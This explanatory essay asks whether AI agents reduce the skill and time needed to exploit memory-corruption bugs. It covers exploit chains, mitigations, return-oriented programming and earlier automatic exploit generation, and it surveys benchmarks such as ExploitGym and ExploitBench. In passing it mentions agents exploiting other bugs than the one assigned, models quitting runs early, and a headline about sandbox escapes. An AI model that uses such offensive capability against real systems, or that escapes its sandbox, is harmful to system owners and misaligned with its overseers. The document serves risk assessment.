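# Does AI lower the skill and time needed to exploit memory-corruption bugs?

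## How memory-corruption exploits work and why they took experts

A memory-corruption vulnerability is a bug that lets input make a program read or write memory it should not touch. Such bugs are typical of C and C++, programming languages that rely on the programmer to check whether data fits the space set aside for it. Operating systems and web browsers contain large amounts of code in these languages. An exploit is an input or program that uses one of these bugs to benefit an attacker, most often by letting them run code of their choice on someone else's machine.

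Writing exploits used to be a job for specialists, who needed days or weeks for each one. AI agents, which are language models that run tools such as compilers and debuggers in a loop, can now do some of this work. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities, and the best agents produced working exploits for more than a hundred. How much this lowers the skill and time required depends on what writing an exploit involves.

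### A write past the end of a buffer

A program that reads in a surname might set aside ten bytes of memory, one for each letter. The bytes just after those ten hold the address where the program should resume once it has dealt with the name. If somebody types a surname of fourteen letters and the program copies them all without checking the length, the last four overwrite that address. When the program has finished with the name, it treats those four letters as an address and jumps there. The address is almost certainly not a useful one, and the program crashes.

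The ten boxes are a buffer, and the accident is a buffer overflow. The number is a return address, stored on the stack, the region of memory that holds a program's short-lived variables. Portland State University's course notes, *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, explain that computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, with no hardware tag to mark which bytes are which. An attacker can therefore exploit the overflow by choosing the last four letters, which determine where the program goes next.

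Besides overflows, memory-corruption bugs include use-after-free bugs, in which a program gives a piece of memory back to the system but later uses it anyway. By then, the memory may hold something else.

### From a crash to control

*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) models an exploit as a chain of steps that must all succeed. The chain runs roughly from trigger to corruption, primitive, control and objective.

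The trigger is an input that sets off the bug. On its own, it usually only crashes the program. Security people often call it a proof of concept, which is a little misleading because it proves only that the bug exists. Making one requires knowing the program's input format well enough to reach the faulty line. Fuzzers automated much of this work long ago by running programs on thousands of malformed inputs and watching for crashes.

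The effect of the stray write depends on what it hits, so the attacker has to know what lies next to the buffer in the running program. The source code alone isn't enough to work this out, because the compiler decides much of the layout. On the heap, the region for longer-lived data, what lies next to the buffer depends on which blocks of memory the program has already allocated and freed.

A single stray write is seldom enough for an exploit, so developers turn it into a primitive, a limited but repeatable ability such as reading chosen memory. Corrupting one stored address can cause a second, more useful memory error, and Szekeres and colleagues draw this part of their model as a loop. This step is the most like a craft because each program gives the developer different pieces to work with.

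Control means deciding which instruction the processor executes next. To gain it, the attacker needs a place to overwrite and the exact address to put there. Reaching the attacker's objective, such as a command prompt or administrator rights, also takes knowledge of the operating system and its permissions.

No single idea behind these exploits is especially deep, but an attacker has to get a great many details right at once. *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014) lists some of what an attacker must know in detail, including how the processor fetches instructions, how functions call one another, and how many bytes lie between the buffer and the return address. Even the experts at Carnegie Mellon who did that work needed almost a year to stop finding mistakes in their own model of one small group of processor instructions. Exploits are also brittle, because starting the same program from a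 different folder can shift its memory enough to break one. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) notes that most of the proof-of-concept exploits in popular advisories do not work without some modification.

The kernel, the core of an operating system, is harder to exploit than ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues give four reasons. Every process shares the kernel's heap, so its layout is hard to predict. Many kernel bugs depend on timing that the attacker only partly controls. A different kernel version or configuration may need a different strategy. Finally, a crash gives the attacker little information.

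*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) examined 207 exploits from an expert private research group, using data from 2002 to 2016. The group developed over 70% of them in 31 days or less each. Threatpost, reporting on the same study, gives a median of 22 days and a maximum of two and a half years. Only a little over half of the vulnerabilities were memory corruption, so these figures describe exploit development in general. Ablon treated the group as a stand-in for a nation state, and the data don't show how long a competent programmer without the group's training would have needed, or whether such a person would have finished.

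### What the mitigations stop

The obvious fix is to check every memory access, but this slowed programs too much to be widely adopted. Szekeres and colleagues report that one of the most thorough systems for C slowed programs by 67% on average, and that defences rarely reach production if they slow programs by more than about 10%. Rewriting billions of lines of C and C++ in safer languages looked no more realistic. So the industry settled for mitigations, which make a bug harder to exploit without removing it.

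Non-executable memory stops an attacker from sending in code as data and then running it. The system allows each page of memory to be writable or executable, but not both. On Windows, this protection is called Data Execution Prevention.

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places a program's parts at different addresses on different runs, which stops an attacker who needs to know where something is. Szekeres and colleagues rated it the most comprehensive protection then in use against hijacking. But it depends on keeping the addresses secret, and a bug that leaks memory contents can reveal them. This is one reason exploit developers value the ability to read memory as well as the ability to write to it.

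A stack canary is a random value that the program places between its buffers and the return address and checks before using that address. The check detects an overflow that overwrites everything between a buffer and the return address, but it misses a write that leaves the canary unchanged.

Control-flow integrity acts later, when the program is about to jump to an address it has read from memory, and blocks the jump if the program's design does not allow that destination. A shadow stack applies a stricter check, but only to returns. The system keeps a protected second copy of every return address and halts the program if the two copies differ.

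If all of these defences fail, a sandbox stops an attacker who has taken over one component from reaching the rest of the machine, by restricting what that component may do. *SoK: Runtime Integrity* (2024) places such compartments among the defences that limit the consequences of an attack. An attacker who takes over the part of a browser that displays web pages may therefore need a second vulnerability to get at the user's files. Wang and colleagues also describe a smaller sandbox inside V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It keeps a corrupted object from directly giving access to arbitrary memory.

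Most of these mitigations aim to stop attackers from redirecting a program's execution, but an attacker can sometimes succeed by changing only the program's data. For example, a program might store a value that records whether the current user is an administrator. Changing that value makes the program grant administrator rights without redirecting its execution. Researchers call this a data-only or non-control-data attack, and *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) says such attacks are as harmful as those that redirect execution.

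Mitigations changed experts' work but did not end it. In Ablon's data, the defences that arrived around 2007 shifted the type of buffer overflow that the group exploited. Mitigations also made exploits take longer to write, since an exploit for a modern target has to get through several defences in a row. Contestants still exploited Chrome four times at hacking competitions in 2012, when it was already among the most secure browsers.

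### Return-oriented programming

Non-executable memory keeps injected code from running, but the program's own code has to stay executable. Return-oriented programming (ROP) exploits this by stringing together fragments of code already in the target. Each fragment ends in a return instruction, which makes the processor take the address of its next instruction from the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack controls the order in which the fragments run.

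Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues (2012), in *Return-Oriented Programming*, trace the reuse of existing code to 1997, when a researcher known as Solar Designer proposed calling whole functions from the standard C library. Processor makers and operating-system vendors still adopted non-executable memory, perhaps because they thought reuse too limited to matter. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that short fragments of existing code could perform any computation, which made reuse "every bit as powerful" as injecting new code. Roemer and colleagues conjecture that any sufficiently large body of code, on any kind of processor, contains suitable fragments.

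ROP became the standard technique because nearly every target had non-executable memory and plenty of code to reuse. By 2010 a commercial debugger supported it, and by 2011 researchers could automatically assemble the code fragments for many programs. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012, against targets including Internet Explorer, Firefox and Adobe Flash, that all combined ROP with an information leak to defeat both non-executable memory and address randomisation. Stack canaries did not stop any of the six because none gained control through a return address.

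Much of the work of using ROP is well documented, and some of it was automated long before language models. A shadow stack blocks ROP because its code fragments return to addresses that no function call recorded. Without ROP, a developer has to devise another way to exploit the bug, so a target that blocks ROP is a harder test of skill.

### Finding, triggering and exploiting

Finding a bug is only the first step in an attack. *Automatic Exploit Generation* describes a June 2012 experiment in which researchers ran a crude fuzzing script on 1,168 programs from a standard installation of Debian Linux. In 13 minutes, the script produced 756 crashes, which came from 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. The researchers then checked each bug by hand and found that only five would let an attacker take control, even if the system's defences were ignored.

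Some bugs are harmless by luck. Avgerinos and colleagues give the example of a program that copies twelve bytes into a ten-byte buffer. Compilers commonly round the buffer up to sixteen bytes, so the extra two land in unused space. Other bugs only crash the program. Telling these bugs apart from the dangerous ones takes skill, and a failed attempt to exploit a bug doesn't prove that it is harmless, because no general procedure can decide for every program whether a bug is exploitable. In 2013 the Carnegie Mellon group began checking all the programs in the same Debian directory and soon had more than 13,000 bugs. It had shown just over 150 of them to be exploitable, or about one in a hundred, though the true share may be higher because the group's tool missed some exploitable ones.

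*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability for which nobody has publicly released a fix. An attacker who wants a new one must either find, trigger and exploit it, or buy it. An N-day is a vulnerability whose fix or advisory is already public. Somebody else has already found it, and the fix may show where the bug was. The attacker only has to write the exploit during the patch gap, the time between the fix becoming visible and users installing it. Anything that makes exploitation easier therefore makes N-days more dangerous, even if it doesn't help attackers find new bugs.

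### Automatic exploit generation before language models

Attempts to take the expert out of exploitation are older than AI agents. The main line of work treated it as a problem in logic. A technique called symbolic execution follows a program along one path while leaving the input unknown, and collects the conditions that an input must meet to take that path. Avgerinos and colleagues then define an exploit as an input ε that satisfies

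Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true,

where the first condition says that the input sets off the bug and the second that it hands control to the attacker. An automatic solver looks for an ε that meets both.

"AEG: Automatic Exploit Generation" (2011) describes a system that produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, two of them for vulnerabilities nobody had reported. The system took an average of 114.6 seconds per exploit. Based on these results, the paper calls the belief that untrained attackers would struggle to write zero-day exploits "unfounded."

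That was premature, because AEG needed the program's source code and handled two old classes of bug, stack overflows and format-string errors (in which a program treats user input as instructions for formatting text). It was not designed to defeat address randomisation or non-executable memory, and each exploit was specific to one build of the program. For six of the 16 exploits, a person also had to supply part of the input.

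A year later, *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) presented Mayhem, which removed the need for source code. Mayhem exploited 29 programs on Linux and Windows, taking between two seconds and nearly four hours for each, and two of the vulnerabilities were again previously unknown. The bugs were still stack overflows and format-string errors. Every run began with a hint about the input, and in ten of the 29 cases the hint was an input that already crashed the program, so someone had already triggered the bug. For most of the programs where the researchers tried shortening the crashing input, removing one more character could eventually make Mayhem miss the bug within the time limit.

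Mayhem succeeded with four of the five exploitable Debian bugs, taking no more than 28 seconds on each. But in 2014 the same group described the field as "in its infancy". Large programs such as Internet Explorer were still out of reach, they said, and use-after-free bugs and modern heaps had yet to be tackled. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) records that Mayhem was later one of the winning systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored to encourage automatic discovery and patching of vulnerabilities.

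Wang and colleagues (2026) say that earlier systems often relied on strong assumptions: a known class of bug, a fixed primitive, disabled defences, or a heap layout arranged in advance. Heelan writes in *PhD Thesis: Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* that a similar solver-based system he built in 2009 worked on targets with few protections, such as cheap internet-connected devices, but that he did not consider it a reasonable way to exploit real software automatically.

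## What it would mean for AI to lower the barrier

A faster tool doesn't necessarily let more people write exploits. In 2011 AEG took about two minutes per exploit, yet exploiting a web browser still required specialists. Claims about AI often conflate speed with accessibility. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), for instance, calls AI agents an "attack compression technology" that reduces the time, skill and cost of an attack, but any one of these could fall without the others.

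### Time, labour, money and skill

The barrier to exploiting a bug can be measured in four ways: elapsed time, expert labour time, money spent, and the minimum skill needed to produce a working exploit at all. Elapsed time runs from when someone has a bug to when they have a working exploit, while expert labour time counts only the hours a specialist spends on it. An agent that works unattended for ten hours is slower than an expert who finishes in six, but it takes up almost none of an expert's time.

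The cost of developing an exploit with AI is easy to understate. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan describes setting agents to exploit a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. The run that solved the hardest task took just over three hours and cost about $50 in model fees, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel, so the total was nearer $150. That total excludes the labour of an experienced exploit developer, who built the test environment and set the tasks.

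Human work can also come after the model has built an exploit. In early 2026 Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on known Linux bugs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model built one exploit in under a day for under $2,000. The team then spent several days checking and writing up that exploit and one other, though an attacker could skip the write-up.

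Skill is the hardest of the four to measure. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than a similar person achieves without it. The researchers propose measuring completion times and success rates directly, but they offer only a proxy for the knowledge an attacker needs, such as how complex a prompt the model requires. Wang and colleagues also list lower development costs, a larger set of targets and a lower barrier to entry as separate effects.

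### Defining the skill barrier

Take a particular bug in a particular program. Let P(s, t) be the probability that a person of skill s turns it into a working exploit within time t, using whatever tools they have. The skill barrier is the lowest skill at which that probability reaches some chosen level p:

s\*(p, t) = min { s : P(s, t) ≥ p }.

AI lowers the skill barrier only if s\* is lower with AI than without it.

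Suppose, for example, that an expert needs twenty days to write an exploit without AI and two days with it, while a web developer fails either way. AI has saved the expert eighteen days but has not lowered the skill barrier. Now suppose that AI raises the developer's chance of success within a month from 1% to 30%. The barrier has fallen if p is 25%, but not if p is 50%. The appropriate p depends on the attacker. A criminal with fifty bugs to try can accept a low chance of success on each, but a spy agency that wants to get into one particular phone can't.

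A short deadline can make a speed-up look like a drop in the skill required. Suppose a developer needs sixty days to write an exploit alone and twenty with AI. Under a thirty-day deadline, AI lowers the barrier, because the developer can finish only with its help. Given a year, the developer can finish either way. A fair test of skill therefore gives people plenty of time. If they still fail without AI and succeed with it, AI has supplied something they lacked other than time.

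If an agent working alone succeeds with probability p after a one-line request, then anyone who can type the request has that chance of success without any other skill. But benchmarks seldom test this. ExploitGym gives the agent the source code, the build scripts, a trigger, a description of the bug and a running target to attack. A beginner would have to assemble all this, or get the agent to do it, before the score applied to them.

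### The argument in five premises

People who say that AI lowers the barrier usually have a further conclusion in mind, which is that more people will carry out attacks. For a given attacker, that takes five premises:

1. Writing exploits was what held this attacker back.
2. AI agents can write exploits for real targets.
3. The person running the agent does not need the expertise that the agent replaces.
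4. The exploits work outside the laboratory.
5. The attacker can get such a model.

AI lowers the skill barrier once there is a capable agent that attackers can obtain and use without knowing how to write exploits. This leads to more attacks only if writing exploits was what held attackers back and the resulting exploits work against real targets. Each of these conditions can hold for one attacker but not another.

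An AI agent that writes exploits could make a small surveillance firm viable if the firm has bought the details of several browser bugs but employs nobody who can exploit them. It would do little for a ransomware gang that logs in with stolen passwords. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, recalls that the two criminals who breached Uber in 2016 held over 100,000 working credentials and had used two sets by the time of their arrest. AI might well have helped with their shortage of time, but they had no use for a memory-corruption exploit. About 31% of breaches start with a software vulnerability of any kind, according to Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, so most do not start with an exploit. Rodriguez and colleagues build their framework around the bottlenecks in an attack, since reducing the effort an easy stage takes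 changes little. But they count exploit development among the stages that have confined complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

Whether agents can exploit memory-corruption bugs depends on the target. Heelan is "almost certain" that the models of January 2026 could produce working exploits within a week for a huge number of cheap internet-connected devices, such as cameras, though Heelan had not tested this prediction. Heelan also warns that Chrome's JavaScript engine is at least ten times as complex as QuickJS, so success against QuickJS doesn't establish that an agent could exploit an up-to-date copy of Chrome. Stronger models have since narrowed the gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of 41 known bugs in Chrome's engine to run code of its choice.

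The target's mitigations matter in a similar way. Carlini and colleagues distinguish mitigations that impose a hard barrier, such as address randomisation, from those that mainly make exploitation tedious. The second kind hinders an agent less than a human expert, because an agent can do more of the tedious work.

Whether AI lowers the skill barrier depends mostly on the premise about the operator. If a veteran exploit developer and a web developer run the same agent on the same bug and it gets stuck, the veteran can see why. Bajaj and colleagues saw something similar when they set an agent to exploit a Linux kernel bug with modern defences switched on. The agent failed at one obstacle for two days. A human expert then analysed the code and found a way forward, and the agent completed the exploit. The researchers noticed that the agent had to try a technique and hit an error before it could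 tell that the technique didn't fit, while a trained expert could rule it out in advance. They conclude that on a hardened kernel "human expertise remains necessary" at critical steps.

That conclusion may not hold for models newer than the one they used, Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues describe a bug in FreeBSD, another operating system, that Opus 4.6 could exploit only with human guidance and that Mythos Preview exploited with none. (FreeBSD is an easier target than a hardened Linux kernel.) They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This is the best anecdotal evidence for the premise, but the engineers write software for a living, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of them tried and failed. True beginners have had some success too. Otto (2026), in *I’ve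 never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience found a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free models. But finding a flaw in a website plugin is much easier than exploiting a memory-corruption bug, and only trials that compare people with and without AI can measure the uplift.

One good reason to expect operators to need less expertise is that exploits are easy to check. As Heelan points out, an exploit lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do, so a program can run it and see whether that happened. An operator who couldn't judge the agent's reasoning can still tell whether the exploit worked.

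The exploit may work only on the operator's own machine, though. Failures may not matter to an attacker targeting thousands of unpatched home routers, but a single crash could end an attack on a bank whose security team is watching. Cheng and colleagues note that real attackers may get only one attempt, which makes reliability critical. Heelan distinguishes problems an agent can solve offline, with unlimited retries, from those it must solve inside the victim's network, where a wrong move gets it thrown out. Writing an exploit is mostly an offline problem, unlike using it. Tests have been slower to cover live defences. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview can exploit weakly secured systems, but left networks with active monitoring and incident response to future work. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, quotes a Google analyst who says that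 autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity and may be easier to detect, but that thieves may not care if they can take the data before anyone stops them.

Access to the model is the premise that has changed fastest. In April 2026, an unskilled attacker with a stolen login for a leading company's model had a large advantage over one with only an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available in six to twelve months. Sabin reports that by November an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks was describing open-weight models as "getting close to frontier-level capabilities". Sabin also reports that Amazon found hackers stealing access to AI models and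 using it in further attacks.

### Who claims what

Cheng and colleagues, security researchers at Anthropic, write that as models like Mythos Preview spread, exploit development "will require dramatically less specialist expertise". Heelan claims that states and criminal groups will soon be limited by how many tokens (the units of text that models process) they can pay for over time, not by how many hackers they employ. That claim is about labour rather than skill, because such a group could still need one very good hacker to set everything up.

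Mathias Payer's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* predicts that exploits will become a "cheap commodity", which would destroy the market for them. Payer, who helped write the 2013 model of exploits as a chain of steps, also thinks that agents currently favour attackers. Thomas Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* similarly puts the new price of elite attention at close to zero. Cheap exploits could matter a great deal even if writing them took as much skill as ever, because people with enough money have long been able to buy exploits without knowing how to write them, and lower prices let in more buyers.

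OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) makes a more cautious claim about skill, that AI reduced the expertise needed but did not eliminate it, whether agents worked autonomously or people guided the model. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, compared the two approaches on live targets. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while guided attacks could be quieter, so an operator's skill still made attacks somewhat stealthier.

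Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike is at the other end. He told the Washington Post that "Anyone can be a super-hacker now", in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026). He was talking about tools that automate whole break-ins, many of which need no memory-corruption exploit.

It is also unclear whether beginners gain most. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack by attackers ranging from amateurs to state agencies. They found that AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. Their figures came from estimates by experts and by language models standing in for experts, and they predate Mythos Preview.

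Most of these people could be right at once, because an exploit can take little money, time and labour to produce and still require someone who knows what to do when the agent gets stuck. They disagree about how often the agent needs that help, which can't be settled with phrases like "dramatically less" and "not eliminated" unless they come with a target, a deadline and a success rate.

### Epoch AI's review

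Anthropic sells the models it warns about, and sceptics suspected it of exaggerating. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate abilities because Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one exploitation index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some sceptics had called the two models equal, and they had some basis for it. Some early comparisons used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, and others relied on benchmarks where both models were already close to the maximum score. Harder tests, including ExploitGym,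 later showed a gap between the two models.

Many of the benchmarks in the index concern web applications, whole networks or smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), so the seven-month figure isn't specific to memory-corruption exploits. The index also scores models working without a person, so it is good evidence that agents can do the work but doesn't show how much their operators have to know.

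Epoch was less sure how much Mythos Preview helps with finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, after Anthropic gave its partners access to the model. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs on that budget. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the bugs Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited networking library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's advantage is more in judging severity and raising fewer false alarms overall than in finding bugs, partly because a model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected bug is real.

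Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were more than hype and that wide access to them would force defenders to patch much faster. By August, Epoch's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* placed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alongside Anthropic's Mythos, both far above the earlier trend.

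## What AI agents can exploit on their own

The most direct evidence that agents can write exploits for real software comes from benchmarks in which the agent gets no help once it starts. The largest is ExploitGym, released in May 2026. It contains 898 bugs from widely used software, all of which developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video library FFmpeg, 185 are in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 are in the Linux kernel.

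### Real bugs with a trigger supplied

The agent starts each task with a trigger and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. To prove success, it must submit a secret string called a flag. The test software generates a new flag for each target and stores it where the agent can reach it only by running code it has no permission to run. Wang and colleagues switched mitigations off for the main runs. The agents exploited far fewer of the same bugs with mitigations on. The models ran without their developers' usual safety filters.

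The agent must also exploit the bug it was given. Old versions of a program often contain several bugs, some of them easier to exploit, and the model's training data may include published ones. An AI judge reads the record of each run and identifies which bug the exploit used. On 58 runs labelled by human experts, a judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, while one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly gave credit on the other two. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's runs, so that model's total may be a few too high.

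Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the bugs (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). GPT-5.4, in a version seven weeks older than the GPT-5.5 version, exploited 54. No other model exploited more than 15. The comparison between the top two isn't perfectly even. Cheng and colleagues describe the models' prompts as identical, but Wang and colleagues record that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

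In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 started with a five-line trigger that was far from a working exploit. The trigger crashed only a special debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error message in the normal version. The agent worked out why the error occurred, found a different input that made V8 read memory it shouldn't, and built on that until it could run its own code. It could no longer do so when V8's defences were turned back on.

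Nobody knows how many of the 898 bugs are exploitable, so a score of 17% may be better than it sounds. In the Debian experiment of 2012, only five of 52 crashing bugs were exploitable, and even a perfect exploit developer might score well below 100% here. All the ExploitGym runs together, including some longer ones, exploited 239 different bugs. Mythos Preview exploited 157, about two-thirds as many.

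The scores also depend on how long a model works on each bug. The newer Opus 4.7 exploited only seven bugs, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, largely because its runs, which averaged 14 minutes, often ended early with the conclusion that a bug was unexploitable.

Wang and colleagues call V8 substantially harder than ordinary programs. The totals don't clearly support this for the strongest models, since Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the bugs in both V8 and ordinary programs, and GPT-5.5 exploited about 14% in both. However, the two sets of bugs differ because some of the V8 bugs came from human researchers, who tend to report more serious ones. The gap between models was clear on the kernel, where GPT-5.5 exploited 22 bugs, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one.

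If any route to the flag counts, Mythos Preview's total rises to 226 and GPT-5.5's to 210, which nearly closes the gap between them. When an agent used a different bug, it had usually come across a more useful one near the bug it was studying. More rarely, it gave up on the supplied bug and searched the rest of the program for another. The stricter count is better for comparing models on the same problem, but an attacker wouldn't care which bug worked.

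Two hours was too short for some of the bugs. Wang and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview for six hours per bug. Opus 4.6 produced about 15 exploits in the first half hour and almost none afterwards. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours, with no clear levelling off. Across all the models, the two-hour runs produced exploits for 190 different bugs, and the six-hour runs added another 49, although some of those may have come from having a second try rather than from the extra time.

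### Where agents get stuck

ExploitGym records only success or failure, so it can't show how far the failed runs got. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work into 16 capabilities in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, building primitives inside V8's sandbox, reading or writing memory outside it, and finally taking control and running code. Software checks each capability several times with a different memory layout, so an exploit can't pass by relying on an address copied from an earlier run, and 429 submissions failed this check.

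ExploitBench covers 41 known bugs in V8, with all of V8's standard mitigations switched on. The agent gets the fix for each bug but no trigger. Each run lasts up to 300 turns, and each turn consists of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. The agent's best result from three runs counts.

Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 bugs and used 18 of them to run its own code. Cheng and colleagues report a total of 21, which includes bugs it exploited only in a second set of runs, when the test software reminded it to keep going or wrap up. The two sets together gave it six attempts at each bug. None of the eight publicly available models used any bug to run its own code in either set. GPT-5.5 did so with one bug when it used Codex, OpenAI's own agent software.

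Most of the stronger public models got stuck at V8's sandbox. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the sandbox for 16 bugs and GPT-5.5 for 13, but only GPT-5.5 escaped it in the main runs, on two bugs. Many runs stalled with plenty of turns left, so the turn limit doesn't seem to be the reason. Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on 21 bugs and ran code on 18 of them, so most of its difficulty came before the escape.

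A later test, *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), also withheld the source code. For each of 100 tasks, drawn from 53 open-source projects, agents received two compiled programs, one with the bug and one with the fix, and no description of the difference. Compiling a program removes the names and comments that make source code readable, so the agents had to work out what each program did. Unlike ExploitGym, CyberBinGym gives credit for an exploit that uses a different bug from the one the fix repaired.

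The agents in both benchmarks triggered many more bugs than they exploited:

| Benchmark | Model | Bugs | Triggered | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 (90%) | 18 (44%) |
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 (66%) | 0 |
| ExploitBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 23 (56%) | 0 |
| CyberBinGym | GPT-5.6 | 100 | 88 (88%) | 20 (20%) |
| CyberBinGym | Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85 (85%) | 6 (6%) |
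| CyberBinGym | Kimi K3 | 100 | 64 (64%) | 0 |

*(The ExploitBench rows are for the main runs, without reminders or the developers' own agent software.)*

The same gap appears when the agent has to find the bug itself. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The model produced 595 crashes in the two mildest categories and took full control of ten programs. Opus 4.6 never took full control in the same test.

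Many bugs can't be exploited, which explains some of the gap but not all of it. In CyberBinGym, 22 of the 100 tasks were exploited by at least one agent, so those 22 were possible. On these tasks, Claude Opus 5 got no further than a crash 13 times, and Kimi K3 17 times. On one task, in the data library Apache Arrow, all three agents produced the same kind of crash. Claude Opus 5 concluded that the bug would only let it read memory, while GPT-5.6 changed the input, gained the ability to write to memory, and finished the exploit.

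GPT-5.6 exploited 27.5% of the tasks that Wijayadi and colleagues had rated most complex, compared with 15% of the simplest, even though it triggered fewer of the bugs in the complex tasks. They suggest that larger programs may offer more material for building primitives, but each group had only 20 to 40 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. When they rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding standard hardening, it exploited only two.

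Fuzzers could already trigger many bugs, so a high trigger rate is weak evidence that AI replaces an exploit developer. Exploitation rates are better evidence, and they were far lower for every model in these tests.

### How quickly the scores have moved

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them as high severity. But when Anthropic had the model try to exploit what it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

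Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. In 29 further attempts, the model gained control of a processor register, which is short of a full exploit. These figures count attempts, not separate bugs. According to *Firefox 147*, an online description of the test, the model works from 50 groups of crashes, so it must have exploited some of them many times. The jump from two to 181 is too large to be luck, but the target was a test program that imitates one part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, so the results don't give a success rate against Firefox as people use it.

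Mythos Preview did better on the Linux kernel in Anthropic's own tests than in ExploitGym. Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 known kernel vulnerabilities, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then wrote working exploits for more than half of those, compared with 6% of the kernel bugs in ExploitGym. Anthropic's tasks were easier in some ways, because the model chose which bugs to exploit, could combine them with others, and didn't have ExploitGym's two-hour limit. The two exploits Anthropic published also need a permission that most hardened machines don't grant.

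All of these exploits started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. Mythos Preview also found kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model "substantially outperforms" Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and the Firefox test. Claude Opus 5 exploited six of the 100 CyberBinGym tasks, but CyberBinGym's results don't include the newer and stronger Mythos 5.1.

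Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model is better at finding vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities is a different skill from exploiting them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as moderately more capable than the previous one in general.

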